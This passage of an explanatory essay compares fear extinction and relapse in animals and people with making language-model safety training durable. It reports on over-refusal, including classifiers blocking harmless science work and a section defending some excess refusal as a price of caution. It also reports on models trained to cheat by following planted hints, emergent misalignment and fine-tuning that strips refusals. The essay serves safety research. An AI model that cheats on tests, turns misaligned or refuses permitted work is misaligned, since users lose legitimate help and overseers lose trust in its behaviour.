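The gradients for people and models are hard to compare in detail. The researchers knew how much the rings differed in size, but Xue and colleagues' three steps only rank requests from more to less similar. Vaguer requests may also seem less risky for reasons unrelated to the training data. A person may fail to see that two rings differ in size, but a language model always receives the exact text, so any confusion in the model must come from how it processes that text.

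### Contrasting safe examples

Xue and colleagues tried an equivalent of human discrimination training on their Llama-3 model, using 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful ones. They compared these with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca:

| Test | Before safety training | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
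| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples worked far better even though there were about 90 times fewer of them. With them, the model's sensitivity on the last two tests in the table rose from about −0.1 before safety training to 1.2. With the general examples, the model refused nearly everything, so it hardly discriminated.

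Xue and colleagues' method only partly corrected excessive refusal, and it slightly weakened the refusal of harmful requests. They write that it reduced refusal below its original level, but none of their ten comparisons on two models shows this. That level is not a fair target, because the original models also answered most harmful requests.

Safety fine-tuning may leave out the harmless prompts that most need correction. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* sampled four answers to each harmless prompt that looked like an attempt to evade safety training, and used a prompt only if the model had answered it at least once. The model refused 17.5% of the time on average. If that chance had been the same for every prompt, it would have refused all four times on only 0.1% of prompts, but it did so on 9%. Its refusals were therefore concentrated on particular prompts, and the selection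 discarded the worst of them. Leaving out these prompts resembles avoidance in anxious people. Developers could include them by taking answers from another model or from a person.

### Partial answers and reasons

Another approach is to reduce the harm a mistaken refusal does. In 2025 OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. The new method scores the safety of the answer and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can while staying safe. If a request could serve good or bad purposes, the model can give general information and leave out the dangerous details.

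*UpSafe°C* gives figures for partial answers, though for a different method. That method reduced full refusals on Hard-1K from 39.9% with ordinary safety training to 30.1%. But partial refusals rose from 1.0% to 9.7%, so the share of prompts that received a full answer barely changed, from 59.1% to 60.2%. The benefit therefore depends on whether the partial answers are useful. Their median length was 2,227 characters, compared with 48 for full refusals, but a long answer isn't necessarily a useful one.

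Partial answers can also reveal too much. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled fewer harmful requests safely than Opus 5, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use.

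Safety training can also use answers that explain what is wrong with a request. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) looks at how the structure of training answers could reduce false refusals. Answers that give a reason might cause fewer false refusals than stock refusals do. A stock refusal fits any request, so a model can learn to give it in response to almost any cue. A reason has to mention something specific to the request, and a harmless request usually contains nothing that would justify refusing.

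### Excess refusal as a price of caution

Some excessive refusal is intentional. If answering a harmful request is much worse than refusing a harmless one, a developer should accept many false alarms, just as a person should react to an unlikely but serious danger. Anthropic makes this argument for the classifiers around Fable 5.1. Because the model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work.

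Classifiers can block far more requests than the model itself refuses. When a classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of at most 0.59% for the same model without classifiers.

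A cautious product may still be better for users than no access to the stronger model. *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on the release, argues that without such safeguards Anthropic would not have offered the stronger model to the public, so users would have had the older model all the time instead of about 5% of the time. It adds that Anthropic should work to reduce that share to 1% and then 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

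How much caution is worthwhile depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are harmful and a model moves from the first row of the signal-detection example to the last. It would give 15 fewer harmful answers and refuse about 57,000 more harmless requests, or about 3,800 for each harmful answer prevented. A developer might accept that trade-off to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent an offensive joke. A single threshold for every subject would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

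Caution does not justify refusals that come from confusion, because telling harmful and harmless requests apart more accurately would reduce them without letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic's later changes suggest that some of the excess refusals came from such confusion. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Part of that reduction may reflect a more permissive policy. The evidence from cybersecurity is clearer, because Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's had, while catching every harmful example in Anthropic's test of their coverage.

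## Trials of methods to make suppression last

Therapists have tried several methods to keep extinguished fears from returning after treatment, and developers have done the same for suppressed behaviour after safety training. Both have had mixed results. The machine-learning researchers did not derive their methods from work on extinction, so pairing these with clinical methods is a matter of interpretation, and some pairs match better than others.

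### Extinction in several contexts

Varying the context should make extinction last longer, because no single context can then account for most of the drop in responding. *Conducting exposure treatment in multiple contexts can prevent relapse* (1998) reports the first test of this idea. Rats learned to fear a cue in one chamber, then went through extinction in either one or three other chambers. The rats that had extinction in three chambers were less afraid of the cue when tested in yet another chamber.

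Bustamante, Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Extinction in multiple contexts reduces the return of extinguished responses*, combined 25 studies, 18 of them in people, that compared extinction in several contexts with extinction in one. Using several contexts reduced the return of the response by an average of 0.92 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.16). If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant in the several-context groups showed less return than about 82% of those in the single-context groups. However, results varied more between studies than chance would explain, and one of two tests found signs of publication bias. Only two of the human studies involved diagnosed patients. Every study tested renewal, sometimes combined with a delay, so the average does not apply to reinstatement or relearning.

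The method can also fail in the laboratory. In *Extinction in multiple contexts*, rats lost part of their extinction learning each time the chamber changed, so they showed more fear during training than rats that stayed in one chamber. Renewal was just as strong in both groups afterwards.

In *Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression through hippocampal dopamine D2R-dependent memory updating*, Hammerman, Penna and colleagues (2026) played mice 12 tones without shock on each of three days, either in the same chamber or in three different ones. Two days later, the mice trained in three chambers froze less than the others in new surroundings, but not in the chamber where they had first been shocked. Unannounced shocks brought back fear equally in both groups. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts a benefit in the original chamber too, because extinction in several chambers should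 weaken the tone's own association with shock more than extinction in one.

After 30 days, the advantage in new surroundings had disappeared, partly because the mice trained in one chamber had improved. Their earlier test, in an unfamiliar chamber without shock, seems to have served as further extinction. When Hammerman and colleagues gave other mice the first test in a familiar extinction chamber instead, the advantage lasted.

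In patients, the benefit may be short-lived. Shiban, Schelhorn and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of combined multiple contexts and multiple stimuli exposure in spider phobia*, treated 58 people in virtual reality, using one or four virtual settings and one or four spiders. Using several settings reduced the return of fear straight after treatment but not at follow-up. In tests where patients had to approach a real spider, treatment with several virtual spiders seemed to help at both times. Combining the two methods was no better, though with only about 15 patients in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

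For a language model, the nearest equivalent is safety training that covers many formats, languages and kinds of task. Mai and Kaczér tried something similar by attaching sentences from the bad training data to half of their safety examples, which left far fewer misaligned answers when the old topic came up. But they brought the original context into safety training, whereas the rats went through extinction in several new contexts. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic also list more varied safety training among the remedies that worked for models that had learned to cheat in coding tasks. If the animal findings carry over, safety training in several languages should also protect a model in a language left out of that training, but neither result shows whether it does.

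This method may work less well in models than in rats because of pretraining. In the second experiment of *Conducting exposure treatment in multiple contexts can prevent relapse*, all the rats underwent extinction in three chambers, but some had first learned the fear in three chambers and others in one. The first group was more afraid when tested somewhere new. Chao and McConnell (2023), in *Increased Generalization of the Mechanisms*, attribute this to broader generalisation of the first learning, since the number of contexts did not affect how strongly their participants associated the cue with the outcome. Pretraining exposes a language model to harmful text in a huge variety of contexts. If the rat result carries over, adding a few formats to safety training may do little to offset that exposure.

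### Practice at recovering from a bad start

Avoidance can make a fear last, so therapists try to stop patients from escaping during exposure. Safety-trained models may have a similar problem, since a model that always opens with a refusal gets no practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, a paper for the NeurIPS conference, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that provides this practice. They took the idea from imitation learning, where a system that copies an expert also has to train on the situations its own mistakes lead to.

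The researchers tested the method on two model organisms. The first cheated on multiple-choice questions. They trained it on 2,000 questions, 80% of which came with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a fragment of grading code, that pointed to a wrong answer. The training answers followed the hint. The second organism learned to write insecure code and then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, as in Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. A developer can write corrections aimed directly at the cheating, but has to rely on general safety data for the broader misalignment.

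The method is called Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, or PEARL, and works as follows:

1. The misbehaving model answers the training prompts, and the researchers store the answers that a judge marks as bad.
2. The model may then have a short round of supervised training on good answers.
3. For each prompt, the model writes several answers from scratch. It also writes several continuations of a stored bad answer, which the researchers cut off at a random point.
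4. Each continuation earns a reward for good behaviour, such as +1 for the correct option and −1 for the option in the hint. The borrowed opening earns nothing and has no direct effect on the weights.
5. Training makes continuations more likely if they scored above the average for the same starting point and less likely if they scored below it, while a penalty limits drift from a reference model.

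In step 5, the method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four continuations recovers and earns +1 while the others earn −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the successful continuation scores about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four earned +1, the method would discard the group because there would be no difference to learn from. A model that already behaves well from a clean start therefore learns little from more clean starts, but it can learn from bad openings because it still sometimes fails to recover from them.

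The researchers compared PEARL with supervised training on correct answers and with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that uses only clean starts. In another comparison, supervised training taught the model to correct itself after a bad opening. They measured cheating as the share of questions that a model answered correctly without a hint but got wrong, by following the hint, when one was present. They then retrained the models either on cheating examples or on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning. These are the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model:

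| Suppression method | Before retraining | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Supervised training with bad openings | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL clearly did best on this model, though cheating still rose about elevenfold after training on 2,000 cheating examples. After training on reasoning data, the cheating rate roughly doubled with all three methods tested, so PEARL's lower final rate mostly reflects its lower starting point. Adding bad openings to supervised training did not help, which suggests that the model has to recover from a bad opening on its own and be rewarded for it.

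On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, the cheating rate after 500 cheating examples was about 7.5% with both PEARL and supervised training. After 2,000 examples, the rate was lower with supervised training. He and colleagues suggest that supervised training benefits from corrections aimed at a narrow cue. GRPO without a supervised round left cheating at 74.8% on this model. Training on reasoning data then reduced the rate to 5.2%, so apparently unrelated data can also reduce a bad behaviour.

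For the broader misalignment, the researchers retrained GPT-OSS-20B on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code. GRPO and PEARL both followed a supervised round in this comparison:

| Model | Misaligned answers before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised training on safety data | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
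| Supervised training on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards for PEARL and also graded these answers, so the model could have learned to write answers that score well with this grader in particular. But when three other models did the grading, the misalignment rate for PEARL was also at most 0.5% after 18,000 examples. On 48 questions that no stage of training had used, the rate was 2.0%, compared with 10.4% for supervised safety training. PEARL also generates more answers per prompt than ordinary GRPO, but when both methods generated 24, the final rates were 0.12% for PEARL and 1.5% for GRPO. Retraining on reasoning data did not bring the misalignment back after any of the methods the researchers tested this way.

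The first row of the table is the baseline for the relapse comparison, showing how quickly a model with no history of misalignment becomes misaligned. All the suppressed models in the table became misaligned more slowly than this original model. If suppression had left a strong hidden tendency, they should have shown rapid reacquisition and become misaligned sooner. A tendency could still have survived, because the suppressed models had received extra safety training that the original model had not, and this could have slowed relearning enough to hide it. A fair control would give the original model the same safety training before showing it insecure code.

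PEARL needs a judge that can recognise the bad behaviour. Its stored answers come from a single misbehaving model, so it covers only the failures that this model shows. For He and colleagues, durability means resistance to further training. Such resistance does not establish that PEARL prevents renewal, in which the weights stay fixed and only the context changes.

### Gradual extinction

To keep rats from treating extinction as a new situation, Gershman and colleagues gave them 24 tones and paired the 1st, 3rd, 6th, 10th and 15th with shock, so that the shocks became rarer. Spontaneous recovery and reinstatement were weaker than after ordinary extinction, and weaker than in rats that received the same number of shocks at shrinking intervals, so the order of the shocks mattered as well as their number. Weakening the shock from day to day can also reduce reinstatement in rats, but giving the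 same shocks in scrambled order does not.

*The effect of gradual extinction training* tested Gershman and colleagues' schedule on 108 people, divided equally between standard, gradual and reversed extinction. The result was inconclusive because neither skin conductance nor expectations of shock showed extinction in the gradual and reversed groups, so there was no lost fear that could return. Some participants' ratings suggest they had worked out the pattern of shocks and continued to expect the next one.

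Earlier human studies described in the same paper also gave mixed results. One with 31 people found a weaker startle response after gradual extinction, but the difference was already present before the test for return. In another, which used chocolate mousse instead of shock, people relearned to expect mousse more slowly after gradual extinction, but their desire for it was unaffected. Three experiments with 107, 157 and 75 people found no advantage in either relearning or reinstatement.

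The equivalent of gradual extinction for a language model would be a dataset in which good answers slowly replace bad ones. Safety training usually switches to good answers at once, as standard extinction does. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* is related but does not phase out bad answers. PEARL uses bad openings throughout and chooses their length at random, so it is not gradual either. None of these trials is therefore a good equivalent of gradual extinction, and the results in humans give little reason to assume that one would work.

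### Reminders and booster sessions

A reminder is a light, sound or object that is present during extinction and appears again at the test. In *The Effect of Extinction Cues on Response Recovery*, Alfaro, San Martín and colleagues (2022) combined 37 studies and found that reminders reduced the return of responses by 0.71 standard deviations. The effect was larger for spontaneous recovery than for other forms of return, and larger in animals than in people. There were signs of publication bias, so the true average effect may be smaller.

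A reminder may need to appear very consistently during extinction to reduce renewal. Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa (2025), in *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal*, found that a reminder no longer reduced renewal if it had appeared in only 75% of the extinction trials. But a reminder that comes to signal safety during extinction can protect the original fear from extinction.

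A system prompt with safety guidelines resembles a reminder, because a developer can use it both in training and afterwards. But a user who controls the system prompt can delete it, and Arditi and colleagues' edited Llama-2 model was far less safe without its default prompt.

Safety data mixed into later fine-tuning is closer to a booster session, in which a patient returns for more exposure after the main treatment. Hammerman and colleagues' mice, which received unplanned extra extinction, show that a short session can help. In models, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that rehearsing refusals during fine-tuning kept harmful compliance very low, and Guo and colleagues needed as few as ten safety examples to restore refusal after fine-tuning.

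*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* describes a version called SafeHold that needs only eight safety examples. It is meant for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The company chooses the examples in advance and uses them throughout training. The method keeps the probabilities for the first token of an answer close to those of the original model, and it also trains the model to produce the whole refusal.

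The second part is necessary because a response that starts as a refusal can turn into a harmful answer. The researchers trained a model without protection on harmful data and examined 32 requests for which it was still at least 90% likely to start with a refusal. It went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them.

After the same harmful fine-tuning, models with SafeHold had a harmful compliance rate 72 percentage points lower on average than models without it. The SafeHold models refused only 2.73% of the harmless XSTest prompts and wrote correct programs more often than the unprotected models. Using both parts of SafeHold worked better than using either one alone in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

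These are strong results against training data designed to do harm. But SafeHold prevents a loss during training, whereas a clinical booster comes after treatment and may reverse a relapse. SafeHold also requires the company to control the training, because someone who downloads a model's weights and trains it privately can leave out the eight examples.

### Changing the original memory

Some researchers have tried to alter the fear memory itself instead of strengthening extinction. They present the cue once to make the memory unstable, wait, and start extinction before the memory settles again. Early studies in animals and people reported that this permanently weakened recent fears. If so, extinction had changed the old memory instead of adding a second one.

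In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2020) later found that the procedure alone did not keep month-old fear from returning in mice. The fear was back after another month, as it was after ordinary extinction. The procedure prevented this only if the mice had also explored an unfamiliar open area for five minutes, two hours before the recall. These mice showed no renewal or reinstatement either. Exploring three hours before the recall also worked, but exploring one or four hours before did not. Each group had only about ten mice, so this narrow window needs to be confirmed.

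Strong fears are also hard to change. *Using Extinction-Renewal to Circumvent the Memory Strength Boundary Condition* describes rats given ten pairings of tone and shock. A drug given after recall could disrupt this heavily trained fear only if the rats had first gone through extinction and then heard the tone in a different chamber.

The method has failed in people too. In *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size*, volunteers saw one of two threat cues shortly before extinction, which should have made the memory of that cue open to change, but fear of both cues returned.

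Machine-learning researchers don't have to wait for a memory to become unstable, since they can change a network's weights at any time. But they need training to change the weights that produce a behaviour, rather than other weights that mask it. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make unwanted answers less likely, but does nothing to prevent masking. It can also damage the model. When He and colleagues used it on the cheating version of Qwen3-4B, cheating fell to 0.6%, but the model then correctly answered only 0.7% of the questions that came with hints.

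Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, try to block masking directly. They score weights much as *Erase or Hide?* scores neurons, multiplying each weight by the effect of a small increase in it on the log-probability of the unwanted answer. A weight of −0.5 with an effect of 0.2 scores −0.1, so it already works against the answer. Unlearning could make this weight more negative and hide the answer without changing the weights that promote it.

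If a weight's product is zero or negative, the method therefore divides its update by 1 + *β*. If *β* is 9, the weight changes a tenth as much as it otherwise would. A second restriction reduces changes to weights important for harmless knowledge.

The researchers made several models unlearn dangerous facts about biology and computer security, then retrained them on a random fifth of the unlearned material. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions for Qwen2.5-3B, where lower is better and guessing gives about 25%. CIR is an earlier method that disrupts a model's internal representation of the facts:

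| Method | Biology, before retraining | Biology, after | Security, before retraining | Security, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 36.7% | 42.3% | 37.4% | 45.1% |
| CIR | 31.4% | 32.3% | 31.3% | 31.5% |
| CIR's training objective with both restrictions | 30.9% | 31.5% | 29.8% | 31.0% |

Little knowledge returned with either of the last two methods. After retraining, the restrictions improved on CIR by less than one percentage point, so most of the durability seems to come from disrupting the representations, not from blocking masks. On a larger Llama model, gradient ascent did much worse, and retraining raised accuracy on the security questions from 35.4% to 59.6%.

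These results are evidence against the idea that every method of suppression leaves the old learning able to return. However, they concern facts rather than behaviours, and the retraining used the same kind of material as the unlearning. The process also only loosely resembles recall in animals. Training on the unwanted answers activates the weights that produce them, much as a cue activates a memory, but a network has no equivalent of the few hours after recall when an animal's memory is unstable.

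### Preventing the first learning

The surest way to prevent relapse is to prevent the original learning. Psychologists can partly do this by presenting a tone many times before any shock, which slows later fear learning. Therapists can rarely do this for patients, who usually seek help after the fear has begun. Developers of language models have more control because they can filter harmful documents out of the pretraining data.

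Filtering should work best for specific facts. A model with no record of a dangerous fact has nothing to recover, like Deeb and Roger's control model, which had never learned the invented birthdays. But a user can still supply the fact in a prompt or teach it by fine-tuning.

A tendency to help with harmful requests is harder to filter out because it may come from general helpfulness, which a model can learn from entirely harmless text. The results for the original GPT-OSS-20B in He and colleagues' experiment also show that a model that has never had a bad habit can still acquire one. A model trained on filtered data therefore still needs safety training.

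Developers can also keep bad examples in the data and use inoculation prompting to limit what the model learns from them. He et al. trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code with a system prompt that described a malicious assistant. When tested without this prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% after ordinary training on the same code.

The protection from inoculation was only moderately durable. Misaligned answers rose to 9.3% after 2,000 further examples of insecure code and to 16.2% after 18,000. That is better than the original model but much worse than PEARL or GRPO. Inoculation can also leave the behaviour tied to similar prompts. It is therefore more useful for limiting the damage from bad data that a developer can't remove than as the only defence in a model that others will retrain.

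### Clinical predictions still to test in models

Several results from extinction research have not been tested directly in language models. If models follow the same rules as animals, a safety prompt should protect less well when it appeared in only three quarters of the safety examples than when it appeared in all of them. Safety training in several languages should also help less when the model first learned the bad behaviour in several languages.

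A third prediction comes from unpaired shocks, which are extra shocks given without the tone during extinction. According to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, they reduce later renewal and slow relearning. In the model, these shocks stop the chamber from becoming a safety signal, so the tone has to lose more of its own strength. In safety training, harmless requests with helpful answers could have a similar effect by stopping the chat format from becoming a general signal to refuse. Harmful compliance should then return less easily in other formats.

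Gradual extinction would make a particularly useful test because two theories disagree about it. The researchers could teach a model to follow planted hints, as He and colleagues did, and then divide it into three copies. Each copy would see 800 further questions with hints, in four blocks of 200, followed by correct answers only:

| Copy | Share of training answers that follow the hint |
|---|---|
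| Gradual | 80%, then 60%, 40% and 20% |
| Scrambled | 50% in every block, in random order |
| Abrupt | 0% in every block |

The gradual and scrambled copies would see the same 400 cheating answers, so only the order would differ. The researchers would keep training all three copies on correct answers until they cheated equally rarely, which would avoid the problem that made the human replication inconclusive. They would then freeze the weights and test each copy in a new prompt format. Finally, they would count how many cheating examples it took to bring cheating back to 30%. For comparison, they would measure how fast a model learned to cheat for the first time after receiving the same training on correct answers.

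Latent-cause models predict that cheating will return least in the gradual copy, while the basic Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts no difference. Under that rule, if the hint and the format are equally salient and always appear together, they gain and lose the same amount of strength on every trial, so the hint is left with the same strength whatever the order. If cheating returned less in the gradual copy than in the scrambled one, that would be evidence that the network separates its training into situations, which ordinary error correction does not require.
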